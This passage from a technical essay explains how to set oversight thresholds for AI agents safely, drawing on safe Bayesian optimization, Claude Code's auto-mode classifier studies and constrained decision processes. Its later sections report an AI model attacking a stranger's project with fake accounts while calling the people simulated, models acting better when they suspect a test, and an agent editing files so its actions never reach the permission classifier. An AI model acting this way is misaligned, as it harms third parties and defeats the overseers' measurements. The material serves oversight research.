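The seed also limits where a search can end. Suppose that at the strictest settings a coding agent can't start any risky job, and at the loosest it finishes nearly all of them. In between, it starts many jobs that the check then interrupts, which leaves databases half migrated. Harm might look like this, with straight lines between the settings shown:

| Setting | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
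|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

With a limit of 10, the safe settings are in two separate ranges, from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.5 to 0.8. Harm never changes by more than 20 points per unit, so L = 20 is correct. The search starts at s = 0, where a harm of 8 certifies settings up to 0.1. At 0.1, a harm of 9 certifies settings up to 0.15. The search continues toward 0.2 and never reaches the second range. If the share of harmless jobs that the agent finishes equals s, the agent ends up finishing about 20% of them, when a setting of 0.8 would have let it finish 80% at the same level of harm.

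More trials would not help the search certify a setting on the second island. That would take a reading so low that harm couldn't reach the limit anywhere between the tested setting and that one. Such a reading would also certify the whole gap, which is unsafe, so no correct reading can be that low.

The simplest way to reach a second safe range of thresholds is to start with a known safe threshold in each range. If an older version of the product ran at s = 0.6 for long enough to measure its harm, the search can begin in both ranges. A developer may also be able to cross the unsafe thresholds between them by adjusting another control. If backing up each database before a migration kept harm under the limit at all of those thresholds, the developer could turn backups on, loosen the threshold to 0.6, and turn backups off again.

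Amani and colleagues avoid the trap by assuming a seed set with enough different safe settings to estimate the whole harm function. If harm is linear, the number of settings required grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. But this works only if readings on one island reveal the shape of harm on the other. In the example, harm rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.2, so readings there don't show that it later falls.

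Roboticists have another way to find separate safe regions. *GoSafe* (2021) describes a method that first learns the physical states from which a backup controller can keep a robot safe. It then tries settings across the whole range, but starts each trial in one of those states. The same approach could work for AI oversight only if harm built up slowly enough for the developer to return to a strict threshold in time. That might be true of an agent that deletes files one by one, but not of a model that explains how to make a weapon, because the developer can't take back the reply.

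### Asking a person every time

Oversight seems to come with a known safe starting point. A developer can begin by having a person approve every action or by refusing every request, and both look safe without any measurement.

Anthropic compared human approval with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 (89%).

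| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier did alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so those commands were evidently harder for people to catch too.

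The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

A decline like this can make a stricter threshold more dangerous. Suppose the strictest setting sends every action to a person. By the time a dangerous action arrives, the person has already seen more than 50 requests, and they stop it 5% of the time. A looser setting sends only the highest-scoring actions. It lets 30% of dangerous actions through unseen, but the person gets few requests and stops 17% of the dangerous actions they do see. The looser setting stops about 12% of all dangerous actions (17% of the remaining 70%), more than twice as many as the strictest.

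The 13.6% figure probably understates what a careful engineer would catch on their own production system, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had little to lose by approving a command. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default.

However, its data from ordinary use support the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of that gap may come from differences between the users or their projects.

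Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is consistent with the test, because a person who reviews only a few important changes is less likely to stop paying attention. But a developer who plans to start a search by asking a person every time has to measure how much harm that starting point allows.

### Refusing everything

Automatic refusal is a safer starting point than human approval because a classifier's accuracy, unlike a human reviewer's, doesn't fall as the session goes on. It may well be the right starting point for the most serious kinds of misuse. Anthropic did something similar when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

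But refusing does harm too. A parent who asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed has a good reason to want the answer. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) measured such refusals after a common form of safety training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Averaged over three models, the training cut the success rate of one jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards) from 41% to 3%. It also raised the average refusal rate from 21% to 28% on a set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

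Strict checks also lead users to turn them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Some of those users may have been working in isolated environments where this was reasonable. But Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant requests led its engineers to bypass the checks.

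In the running example, suppose harm is 3 for people who keep the strictest check and 13 for people who switch it off. If a quarter of them switch it off, the average harm is 5.5, the same as if everybody had used s = 0.25. If more than 70% switch it off, the strictest setting is unsafe, and loosening it a little might reduce harm by persuading some people to turn the check back on.

The most dependable seed is therefore a setting that people have already used long enough to measure its harm, including harm from refusals and from users who get round the check. As in the drone trials, that harm must also be somewhat below the limit.

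### What monotone harm buys

If harm is monotone, meaning that loosening the threshold never reduces it, the safe settings form a single interval from 0 up to an edge, with no separate islands. If the developer has established that s = 0.4 is safe, every stricter setting is safe too, without any assumption about L. The developer doesn't have to test those settings, which avoids a lot of testing when each reading takes 100 million actions.

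The developer can't work out from monotonicity alone how far beyond the last reading settings become unsafe. The exploit that added 4 points of harm at s = 0.5 left harm monotone but still led the search to an unsafe setting. To loosen the threshold safely, the developer also needs a Lipschitz constant or a norm bound.

Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, designed an algorithm called M-SafeOpt for this situation. The developer tunes s together with some other choice x, such as which version of a classifier to run. Harm must rise with s for every x, but usefulness can rise or fall. The algorithm also needs these assumptions:

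- The strictest setting, s = 0, is safe for every x.
- The developer has valid norm bounds for harm and usefulness.
- Usefulness rises by at most a known amount U per unit of s.
- Harm rises by at least a known amount m per unit of s.

In each round, M-SafeOpt finds the edge setting for each x, which is the loosest setting at which the top of the harm band is within the limit. It drops any x that could not be the best even in the best case. It then picks the most uncertain of the remaining candidates, which are the edge settings that might lead to something better and the certified settings that look most useful. When usefulness also rises with s, as it usually does for an oversight threshold, the algorithm needs to try only edge settings.

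The minimum growth rate m makes it possible to drop a version x of the classifier. Suppose the developer measures a harm of exactly 7 at s = 0.4 and knows that harm rises by at least 8 points per unit. Harm must reach the limit of 10 by s = 0.4 + 3/8 = 0.775, so no looser setting can be safe. If usefulness rises by at most 50 percentage points per unit, loosening the threshold from 0.4 can add no more than about 19 points. The developer can drop this version if another is already guaranteed to be more useful than this one could be at any safe setting.

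Unlike the guarantees for SafeOpt and StageOpt, the one for M-SafeOpt also limits regret, which is the usefulness lost over the whole search compared with running the best safe setting from the start. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T rounds is at most a constant times

(1 + U/m) × ( β_g √(T γ_g) + β_f √(T γ_f) )

where β and γ are the band multipliers and information gains for harm (g) and usefulness (f). With the squared exponential kernel, this grows only slightly faster than √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Because s = 0 is safe for every x, the comparison is with the best safe setting anywhere, not just the best one the search can reach.

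The bound contains U/m because the edge is harder to locate when harm rises slowly. If a harm reading is uncertain by half a point, the position of the edge is uncertain by 0.05 when harm rises at 10 points per unit, and by 0.5 when it rises at 1 point per unit. Losalka and Scarlett argue that some requirement on how fast harm rises is unavoidable in general, but an oversight threshold may well not meet it. If no harmful request scores between two thresholds, harm does not rise between them, so m is 0 and the bound is infinite. The search would still be safe, because it doesn't use m to certify settings, but it could waste any number of trials.

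Losalka and Scarlett's main example is a clinical trial of two drugs. Toxicity often rises steadily with the dose, while the benefit may peak and then decline. Limiting regret matters because the trial's participants are patients who should benefit too. In a simulated trial, M-SafeOpt tried no unsafe doses and concentrated on doses near the best ones, whereas SafeOpt-MC kept testing poor doses near the safety boundary. The simulation tests the algorithm more than its assumptions, because the researchers chose a toxicity formula that rises with both doses.

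A second version of the algorithm finds the best dose for each type of patient, much as a developer might want a separate threshold for each group of users. The safe starting points are also similar. A dose of zero is an obvious start because it can't poison anyone, but a measure of toxicity leaves out the harm from an untreated disease.

### When stopping an action does harm

The earlier formula for the effect of loosening a threshold counted only the harm from the requests it newly allows. If stopping a request can also do harm, the formula becomes

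g(s′) − g(s) = (number of requests in between) × (average harm if allowed − average harm if stopped)

Harm is monotone only if the last bracket is never negative, which depends on what the system does when it raises an alarm. Guan and colleagues tested several responses to the same alarm. Replacing the reply with a fixed refusal reduced attack success across the models they tested. On one model, with the alarm threshold set for 5% false alarms, it cut the average success rate of two jailbreaks from 50% to 4%. Another response was to regenerate the reply with stronger steering, which alters the model's internal numbers to push it away from harmful answers. Its effect was not monotone, and at some thresholds it made attacks more successful.

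Blocking works consistently because a fixed refusal can't contain dangerous instructions. A developer who wants to ensure that stricter oversight never increases a chatbot's harm therefore has a good reason to choose blocking. A similar guarantee is harder to make for an agent halfway through a task.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, studied a small model that watches an agent and predicts whether it will fail. The predictions were good. Given one failing and one successful example, the model rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When the predicted probability of failure passed a threshold, the system undid the agent's last action and let it try again. On 100 questions that required combining several facts, the agent succeeded as follows:

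| Threshold for intervening | Success |
|---|---|
| Never intervene | 57% |
| 0.9 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 52% |
| 0.7 | 54% |
| 0.6 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 0.4 | 51% |

With only 100 questions, differences of a few points could be chance, but there is no sign here that intervening more often helps. Undoing a random 20% of actions gave a success rate of 48%, so much of the damage seems to come from the interruption itself. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the agent's first two steps, when it was often about to give a correct answer. Another agent was far more sensitive, and its success rate fell from 64% to 38%.

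Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with a simple balance. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful tasks that it spoils. Success then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). On a set of simulated household tasks, a pilot with 50 tasks gave r of about 12% and d of about 56%, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and in the full test the best form of intervention raised success by 2.8 points. A developer could run the same kind of pilot, although 50 tasks is very few. Only about five of them succeeded without intervention in a typical run, so the estimate of d is rough.

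These results matter for safety when an unfinished or misdirected job does damage, as in the example of the half-migrated databases. A wrong quiz answer is not a safety failure, and an interrupted agent that achieves nothing may still be safe.

### Scoring the value of intervening

Changing the threshold can't fix a score that puts cases in the wrong order. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents to a chosen point in a simulated household task and tried every option from there: carrying on, handing the task to an expert, or quitting. Two situations may have the same risk of failure even though the expert can rescue only one. Zhang and colleagues therefore define the value of intervening as the expected result of intervening minus the expected result of carrying on.

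Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% of situations and quitting in 48%. The two kinds of situation were mixed across the whole range of scores, so no threshold could separate them. Making the risk estimates more accurate on average doesn't help if the situations stay in the same order. One standard correction cut a score's calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual rates, from 0.463 to 0.006 without improving the decisions.

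Zhang and colleagues then kept the model's inputs and method the same but trained it to predict the result of intervening instead of the risk of failure. Regret, the average loss compared with the best choice in each situation, fell from 0.51 to 0.09. With the failure score, regret was still 0.275 even when they used the test results to choose the thresholds. On these tasks, changing what the score measures reduced regret more than choosing the best possible thresholds for the failure score.

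The advantage persisted in a live test on 300 new tasks, in which the expert was a stronger language model, GPT-5.4.

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
| Hand over every task | 100% | 40% |
| Hand over when it looks worthwhile | 35% | 45% |

The most cautious policy, handing over every task, succeeded less often than handing over about a third of them. The benefit was large only in the household simulation, where the expert could often rescue a failing task. It was small on two sets of reasoning problems, and on one of those it could have been due to chance. The idea is still useful for coding agents. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm on such an agent by whether the action it triggers, such as a retry, fixes the failure.

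### Counting what an intervention spoils

*SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the damage from intervening to set the threshold. A fast model regularly reads a slower model's reasoning and estimates the probability that the slower model is making a specified mistake, such as trying to answer a question that lacks necessary information. When the mistake seems likely, the system inserts a reminder. If the evidence keeps building and passes a threshold, the system takes over and ends the reasoning, in this case with "I don't know". Lowering the threshold makes the system take over earlier.

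To choose the threshold, Qian and colleagues run the slow model on the same questions with and without intervention. For each candidate threshold, they count the questions that the model gets right on its own but wrong with intervention. They choose the lowest threshold whose count is within a set tolerance of the smallest count. They set the tolerance to zero in their experiments.

For one model, the chosen threshold led to 30 takeovers on 200 calibration questions. The takeovers corrected 18 answers and spoiled 3, compared with leaving the model alone. With only 3 spoiled answers in 200, the true rate of spoiled answers could be from about 0.3% to 4.3%. On the test questions, the model declined to answer 87.2% of the unanswerable ones, up from 70.5%, but it also declined 8.0% of the answerable ones, up from 2.4%.

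A takeover can do harm even when the alarm is correct. In one run, the model made an arithmetic error and got 81/625. It then began checking its work without naming a specific doubt, which was the behaviour the fast model was meant to detect. The system took over, and the wrong answer became final. When Qian and colleagues let the same run continue, the model corrected the error and reached the right answer, 243/625.

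Their count treats every spoiled answer as equally bad, which is reasonable for maths problems. For an oversight threshold, a developer could weight each spoiled task by the damage it does and add the total to g(s). Harm could then be high at the strict end of the scale as well as the loose end, so the developer would have to measure harm at the strictest setting before using it as a seed.

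## When the overseen model changes or notices it is being tested

A developer who has measured harm at the strictest setting still has to assume that it won't change. SafeOpt's proof holds only if the whole harm function stays fixed throughout the search. That assumption is reasonable for a drone that finishes 30 experiments in a few minutes of flight, but a search that requires 100 million actions for each measurement could easily outlast the model being overseen.

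Harm can change when the developer updates the model or the classifier that scores its actions, or when the users or their tasks change. The model may also behave differently when it thinks it is being tested, in which case a test reading may never have matched the harm in ordinary use.

In the running example, suppose the search has settled at s = 0.69, where harm is 9.9. The developer then releases a slightly more reckless version of the model, and true harm becomes 3 + 12s. Harm at 0.69 is now about 11.3, and the boundary has moved from 0.7 to about 0.58. SafeOpt still treats 0.69 as safe, because it never discards a bound.

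### Detecting a change and starting again

*Event-triggered safe Bayesian optimization on quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2024) showed that ordinary safe Bayesian optimization can fail in this way on real machines, which wear out or are given new jobs. The paper's algorithm, ETSO, compares observations with its model's predictions of the system. If the two differ significantly, it stops assuming that nothing has changed, switches to a safe backup controller and starts exploring again. In simulations and on real drones, ETSO stayed safe and performed better over time than existing safe methods.

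ETSO doesn't need advance warning of a change, but its observations have to reveal the change quickly. A drone can provide a new observation within seconds, while observations for an oversight threshold take much longer. Suppose a developer runs at s = 0.6, where harm is 9, and restarts the search if a reading is more than three standard deviations above that. With 100 million actions per reading, the standard deviation is about 0.67 points, so the trigger is at about 11.

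The trigger limits how long an unsafe setting stays in use, but it can't prevent the developer from using one. If harm jumps to 12, the next reading has about a 90% chance of setting off the trigger, but by then the system will have caused about 240 incidents, 40 more than the limit allows. If harm rises only to 10.5, which is still unsafe, each reading has about a 25% chance of setting it off, so the developer would run an unsafe setting for about 400 million actions on average.

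For slow drift, a developer could instead let old readings expire. If harm at any setting rises by at most r points per week, a reading that is t weeks old certifies s′ from s when

u(s) + rt + L|s − s′| ≤ h

With L = 20 and r = 0.1, a fresh reading of 7 at s = 0.4 certifies settings up to 0.55. After ten weeks it certifies settings only up to 0.5, and after just over thirty weeks it no longer certifies even 0.4. This method prevents failures instead of reacting to them, but the developer has to justify r, and a new model can change harm suddenly.

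### Updating the model or the classifier

Developers know when an update is coming, but they still need to work out which of their old measurements it invalidates. If they replace only the classifier, the agent's recorded actions are still good evidence, so they can run those actions through the new classifier and choose a new threshold. If they replace the agent, the recorded actions come from a model that is no longer in use.

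Even replacing the classifier can have surprising effects. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports a test of Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier. Opus 5.5 refused to give a verdict on any of the 197 actions that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. Misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24 unauthorised actions, but false alarms rose from 23 to 134 of 224 authorised actions.

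A developer who looked only at the misses might have concluded that they could loosen the threshold. If a later update stopped the refusals, the misses could come back.

In the same work, giving the classifier more information about an action's targets cut the miss rate from 80% to 56% with Claude Sonnet 5 but raised it from 36% to 53% with GPT-5.6 Luna. A change that improved one classifier in a developer's tests may therefore make its successor worse.

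### Old thresholds and new cases

A threshold can also fail when the model hasn't changed. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer multiple-choice questions or decline when they are too uncertain. They used labelled examples to choose an uncertainty threshold meant to keep the error rate among the answers given to at most 10%. Under a new prompt that asked for reasoning, 20.3% of the answers were wrong. Choosing the threshold again with labelled examples from the new prompt cut this to 6.7%, but the model then answered fewer questions.

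A different mix of users can have a similar effect. Suppose that, at some threshold, 5% of answers to easy questions and 15% of answers to hard ones are wrong. The overall error rate is 10% if half the answers are to hard questions and 13% if 80% are, even though the system hasn't changed. When Salem and colleagues moderately changed the mix of question types while using a single threshold, at least one group exceeded the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials.

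How much a developer can recover by resetting a threshold depends on whether the score still ranks cases in the right order. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, trained a probe on a model's internal numbers while the model judged whether an action should go ahead, then used the same probe while the model chose its own next action. In one check, the probe still ranked every unsafe case above every safe one, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe cases, was 0.500. Because the ranking was perfect, every score must have fallen on the same side of the threshold. Resetting the threshold raised balanced accuracy to 0.972.

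Perfect ranking was unusual. In a harder version of the test, without obvious verbal clues, the best results for the three models ranged from a 0.76 to a 0.88 chance that a random unsafe case ranked above a random safe one.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, examined how errors grow as new cases become less like the old ones. They studied attacks on agents that use tools, such as hidden text in an email that changes the account a payment goes to. A violation is a corrupted value that the check lets through. If a threshold keeps the violation rate at or below α on the original cases, then on new cases

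violation rate ≤ α + TV

Here TV is the total variation distance, the most that any event's probability differs between the old cases and the new ones. It is 0 when the old and new cases have the same distribution and 1 when their distributions don't overlap. A violation is an event, so its probability can't change by more than TV.

The researchers then gradually added noise to the score, with a 2% limit on violations. With one frozen threshold for every value, violations rose from 1.7% to 5.7%. With a separate frozen threshold for each kind of value, such as recipients or message text, violations stayed within the limit until TV reached about 0.41. The formula's upper bound on violations at that point was about 43%, which is far too loose to show a developer when a threshold has become unsafe. When the researchers kept recalibrating as the noise grew, violations stayed between 0.1% and 0.5%.

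Recalibration was much less useful after attackers stopped leaving the exact corrupted value in the text. The chance that the score ranked a corrupted value above a harmless one fell from 0.76 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. A frozen threshold then let through 4.8% of corrupted values on average and up to 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating reduced this to 0.04% but changed or blocked 84% of harmless values, so a developer in that position needs a score that better separates corrupted values from harmless ones.

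### The stress test of auto mode

The effect of new cases also helps explain why two reported miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode differ so much. Anthropic reported 17%, while *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) found 81% in an independent stress test.

The agent received 128 tidying-up tasks, such as deleting old code branches or cancelling stale jobs. Each task included both things the user had authorised the agent to change and very similar things the user had not. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel their job for one ticket when the list also contained other people's jobs. The agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised.

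| | Unauthorised actions | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits inside the project | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Actions the classifier checked | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

Part of the gap comes from file edits, which never reach the classifier. In the stress test, the project folder contained the files that recorded which jobs and stored objects existed, and the agent edited them directly when it couldn't find the usual command.

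The rest of the gap probably comes mainly from the choice of cases. The 52 dangerous actions in Anthropic's data all came from ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues chose cases close to the limit of what the user had allowed. The classifier often can't judge these cases because its input excludes tool outputs, such as a list of who owns which job. It also blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it checked.

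Both miss rates can be right because they describe different sets of actions, and Ji and colleagues say that theirs does not contradict Anthropic's. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference, since even the top of the interval around Anthropic's figure is only about 30%. The stress test was limited to one agent model, one run per task and simulated commands, and another model judged the actions, agreeing with a human on 44 of 50. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since the test in April 2026.

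The miss rate a developer can expect depends on the mix of cases their own users produce. If a quarter of dangerous actions resembled those in the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's, the miss rate would be about 33%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, with the same model, classifier and threshold.

Auto mode's users have changed since Anthropic measured the false alarm rate of 0.4% on its own employees' tool calls. By November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every subscription plan. New subscribers may well use the agent differently from Anthropic's employees.

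### Models that notice tests

A developer can check whether users' tasks have changed by sampling them, but it is harder to find out whether a model behaves differently during tests.

Much of the recent evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when a cybersecurity test by Britain's AISI reached real people. Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs, which took place with the model's usual cyber safeguards off.

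AISI's post on what went wrong, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), accompanies a longer report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). For the report, the researchers recreated the incident with simulated tools. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

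With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Of the seven models the researchers compared, six often attacked in situations where they had said attacking would harm real people. A developer therefore can't estimate harm by asking a model to judge an action.

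Opus 5.5 was the exception, with no attacks to analyse. But it also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended). Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain the improvement over earlier Claude models, because models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. They also found that newer Claude models tended to show more of this awareness in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the recreated incident because it recognised the simulation too often to give trustworthy results.

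XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of tests explains the newer models' behaviour. Both explanations could be true. The results make a fall in measured harm hard to interpret, though they don't show that newer models are as dangerous in ordinary use as Mythos 5.

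A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose a model causes no harm whenever it suspects a test, and behaves as usual otherwise. If it suspects a share a of the tests, then

measured harm = (1 − a) × harm in ordinary use

Suppose an old model and a new one each cause 10 points of harm in ordinary use but none when they suspect a test. If the old model suspects 20% of tests and the new one suspects 60%, the developer would see measured harm fall from 8 points to 4, even though harm in ordinary use hadn't changed.

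If the model in the running example suspected half of the tests, the readings would be 1.5 + 5s. Even the loosest setting would seem to cause only 6.5 points of harm, when it really causes 13, and a search using these readings would certify every setting on the scale. More tests would only narrow the confidence band around the wrong value, because this error doesn't average to zero.

A model that thinks somebody is judging its behaviour may behave better in a test than in ordinary use, but one that thinks nobody can get hurt may behave worse. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming that the people it targeted were simulated.

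A developer who corrects for this by counting only the tests in which the model doesn't mention being tested is assuming that the model always mentions its suspicions. UK AISI found in separate work that all the models it tested could, when asked, reliably tell its test scenarios from real use, so silence is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed. The remaining tests may also underrepresent the most tempting opportunities for harm, since those could be the ones that look most like tests.

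Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says the situation is simulated, partly because some models also say this in real use. A developer can therefore use a bad test result to reject an oversight threshold, but shouldn't use a good result to certify one without separate evidence that the model behaves the same way in ordinary use.

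Such excuses can also distort the severity scores that a developer might use as readings. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a monitor may accept this reasoning and would then score a serious attack as harmless. Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's commentary from auto mode's classifier is a sensible precaution against this.

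### When to return to the safe seed

Each kind of change calls for a different response.

| Event | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| A new version of the overseen model | Return to the seed before release and measure harm there again |
| A new classifier, or a change to its prompt or inputs | Rescore labelled recordings and reset the threshold; return to the seed if the ranking is worse or there are too few labels |
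| A new group of users or a new set of tools | Start the new group at the seed and leave the others where they are |
| A live reading far above the prediction | Return to the seed immediately, then look for the cause |
| A model that suspects tests more often | Stop relying on settings that only test results have certified |

It makes sense to return to the seed before finding the cause of a high reading, because a mistaken return causes only extra false alarms and some lost time. A trigger at three standard deviations would go off by chance about once in 740 readings.

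The share of actions the classifier flags can give an earlier warning. If auto mode's flag rate doubled from 0.4% to 0.8%, a sample of 10,000 actions would be enough to show it. A steady flag rate is less informative. Rahman and colleagues prove that two streams of tool calls can have identical scores and the same average violation rate even if all the violations in one stream affect the most dangerous values and none in the other do.

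Returning to the seed helps only if the seed is still safe. For misuse, a fixed refusal reveals no dangerous information whichever model is behind it, so it should remain a safe seed after most updates. Human approval is less dependable because a new agent that asks for permission more often could tire its reviewers sooner.

Repeating the search for each new model is also slow. In the earlier search with L = 20, getting within 0.01 of the boundary took six steps, or 600 million actions, even with readings treated as exact. A developer that released a new model before the search finished would have to start over without reaching the best setting. But the first two readings were enough to certify settings up to 0.55, so a developer that expects frequent updates can stop there and still get most of the benefit.

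## Exploring safely when actions have lasting effects

Returning to the safe seed restores the old threshold, but not the data an agent deleted in the meantime. The methods so far assume that trying s = 0.4 today doesn't change how much harm s = 0.5 would cause tomorrow, so the developer can try any certified setting next. But during a long task, each action the threshold permits changes what the agent can do afterwards and how much damage a later mistake would cause.

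Suppose a coding agent converting a database to a new format first deletes an old backup to free disk space. Nothing breaks, so a severity score for that action alone would be low. An hour later, the agent makes an ordinary mistake that would have taken ten minutes to fix with the backup, but the data are now lost permanently.

### Rewards, costs and a budget

The standard model of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state x, which includes everything that affects what can happen next, and it takes an action a. The action brings a reward r(x, a) and a cost c(x, a), and determines the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, study a version that runs in episodes of N steps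 and then resets. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

E[ r(x₁, a₁) + … + r(x_N, a_N) ]

subject to

E[ c(x₁, a₁) + … + c(x_N, a_N) ] ≤ h

where h is the budget. For a coding agent, the reward could be finished work and the cost could be points of damage. The oversight threshold is then part of the policy, because it determines which actions go ahead.

The budget limits an average, so a policy can stay within it and still have some disastrous episodes. Learning can cause further failures because the agent doesn't know the costs or transition probabilities at first, and many algorithms try policies that turn out to be over budget. Liu and colleagues list several algorithms whose total excess over K episodes can grow in proportion to √K. If the constant of proportionality were 1, the excess could reach 100 points after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million. The average excess per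 episode would fall from 0.01 to 0.001, but the total would grow tenfold.

One of Liu and colleagues' algorithms keeps the total excess below a constant, however long it runs, but it lets episodes under the limit offset episodes over it. If one episode's policy is 50 points over the limit and the next 50 are each a point under, the recorded excess is zero, even if the first episode destroyed something irreplaceable.

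### Staying within budget while learning

Their other algorithm has a stronger guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within budget in every episode, including the first. This is like the guarantee for safe settings, but it applies to whole policies.

To stay within its cost budget, the agent must start with a policy it knows is strictly safe, meaning that the policy's expected cost is below the budget. The agent runs only this policy until a pessimistic estimate of its cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. After that, the agent runs the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those whose pessimistic cost estimate fits the budget.

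The room to spare determines how long the first phase lasts. If the budget is 10 and the known policy costs 4, the midpoint is 7, so the estimate can be 3 points too high. If the known policy costs 9.5, the estimate can be only 0.25 points too high. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so an agent in the second case needs roughly 144 times as many before it can try anything new. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) shows that algorithms that learn from recorded data also can't guarantee zero violations unless a strictly safe policy exists. Newer work keeps this requirement. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that doesn't know the costs runs only a known safe policy while it makes its first estimates.

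Plaut and colleagues point out that Liu and colleagues' guarantee also requires periodic resets and observed costs. A developer can provide both in a test container by restoring the files after each run and logging every deletion. In live use, nobody can reset a customer's inbox after an agent has sent an email, and the damage from a missed harm may stay hidden for months.

Used as a rule for review, the algorithm would have an agent ask before every consequential action until its record shows a clear margin below the budget. After that, the agent would pause for any plan whose pessimistic cost estimate exceeds the budget. This would be hard to apply to a coding agent, because the algorithm estimates each combination of state and action separately. It therefore needs repeated encounters with the same situations, and a coding agent rarely sees exactly the same project twice.

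### A safe way back

An alternative is to limit the harm in every state the agent enters and use nearby states as evidence. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, adapted SafeOpt to do this. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, starts from a set of safe states and lets the agent enter a new state x′ only if it meets three conditions:

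1. It is safe, meaning that u(x) + L·d(x, x′) ≤ h for some permitted state x, where u is the upper bound on harm and d is the distance between the states.
2. It is reachable, meaning that a single action leads there from a permitted state.
3. It allows a safe return, meaning that some path leads back to the permitted states through states that meet the first condition.

The third condition is necessary because an agent can be in a safe state and still have no action that will keep it safe. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour one metre from a wall is undamaged, but it can't avoid crashing. An agent therefore can't stay safe just by stopping right before an unsafe state, as *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) explains.

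The database job shows how the conditions work together. Suppose the agent converts the data in three batches, and the harm in each state is as follows:

| | No batches converted | 1 batch | 2 batches | 3 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup kept | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
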